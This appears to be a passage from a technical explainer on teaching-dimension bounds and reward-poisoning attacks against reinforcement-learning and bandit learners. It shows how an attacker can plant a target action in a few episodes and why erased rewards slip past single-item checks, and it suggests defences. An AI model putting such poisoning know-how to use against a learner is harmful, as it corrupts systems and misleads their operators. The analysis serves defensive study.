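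At Level 3, the teacher can no longer put the learner in any state it chooses. The worst case is a corridor of D states with several rooms at the end, where one wrong action sends the learner to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Even a learner that has been taught the way gets through with probability only (1 − ε)^D, and it must make the trip A − 1 times for each room. At Level 4, the right action can also fail by chance, which adds a factor of up to 1/p for every step of the corridor.

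The teaching method for Levels 3 and 4 first rewards the learner for following a path to one state and then teaches the desired action there. It starts with the states at the far end of a path and works back toward the start, so it never has to undo a finished lesson to reach the next state.

When every state is reasonably easy to reach, teachers at Levels 3 and 4 need a number of steps proportional to HSA, while the best guarantee for an unaided learner grows as H³SA. The unaided learner has a different goal, though, because it only has to find a nearly optimal policy. Demonstrating the right actions is faster still, because the learner doesn't have to discover them.

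The same numbers apply to an attacker, but an attack may take fewer steps. The teaching dimension counts the steps needed to teach the whole target policy in the hardest environment, from the hardest starting table. An attacker may only care about one action. If it is the action taken in the state where every episode starts, the attack needs only three episodes, or 60 steps, on average in the example, even at Level 4. More random exploration would make distant states harder to attack, but would slow honest teaching just as much.

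The count also leaves out the size of the rewards, which the theory does not limit, and assumes that the teacher can read the learner's table. Training stops as soon as the learner has the target policy, whereas the bandits never stop learning, so their attacker has to keep altering rewards for as long as they explore.

### Why checking single items isn't enough

A filter for false labels or strange images won't detect a reshuffled dataset, because every example is genuine. Altered rewards can pass similar checks. In the advert example, erasing a click makes the user look uninterested.

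Examining several rewards together makes the attack easier to detect, but the attack leaves few rewards to examine. If 30 per cent of users normally click on an advert, six users in a row will ignore it about 12 per cent of the time, so six erased clicks would be weak evidence of an attack. The operator could compare the learner's rewards with a separate record of the clicks, if the attacker can't alter that too. Showing the abandoned adverts more often would also give more evidence, but it would reduce clicks if the learner was right to abandon them.
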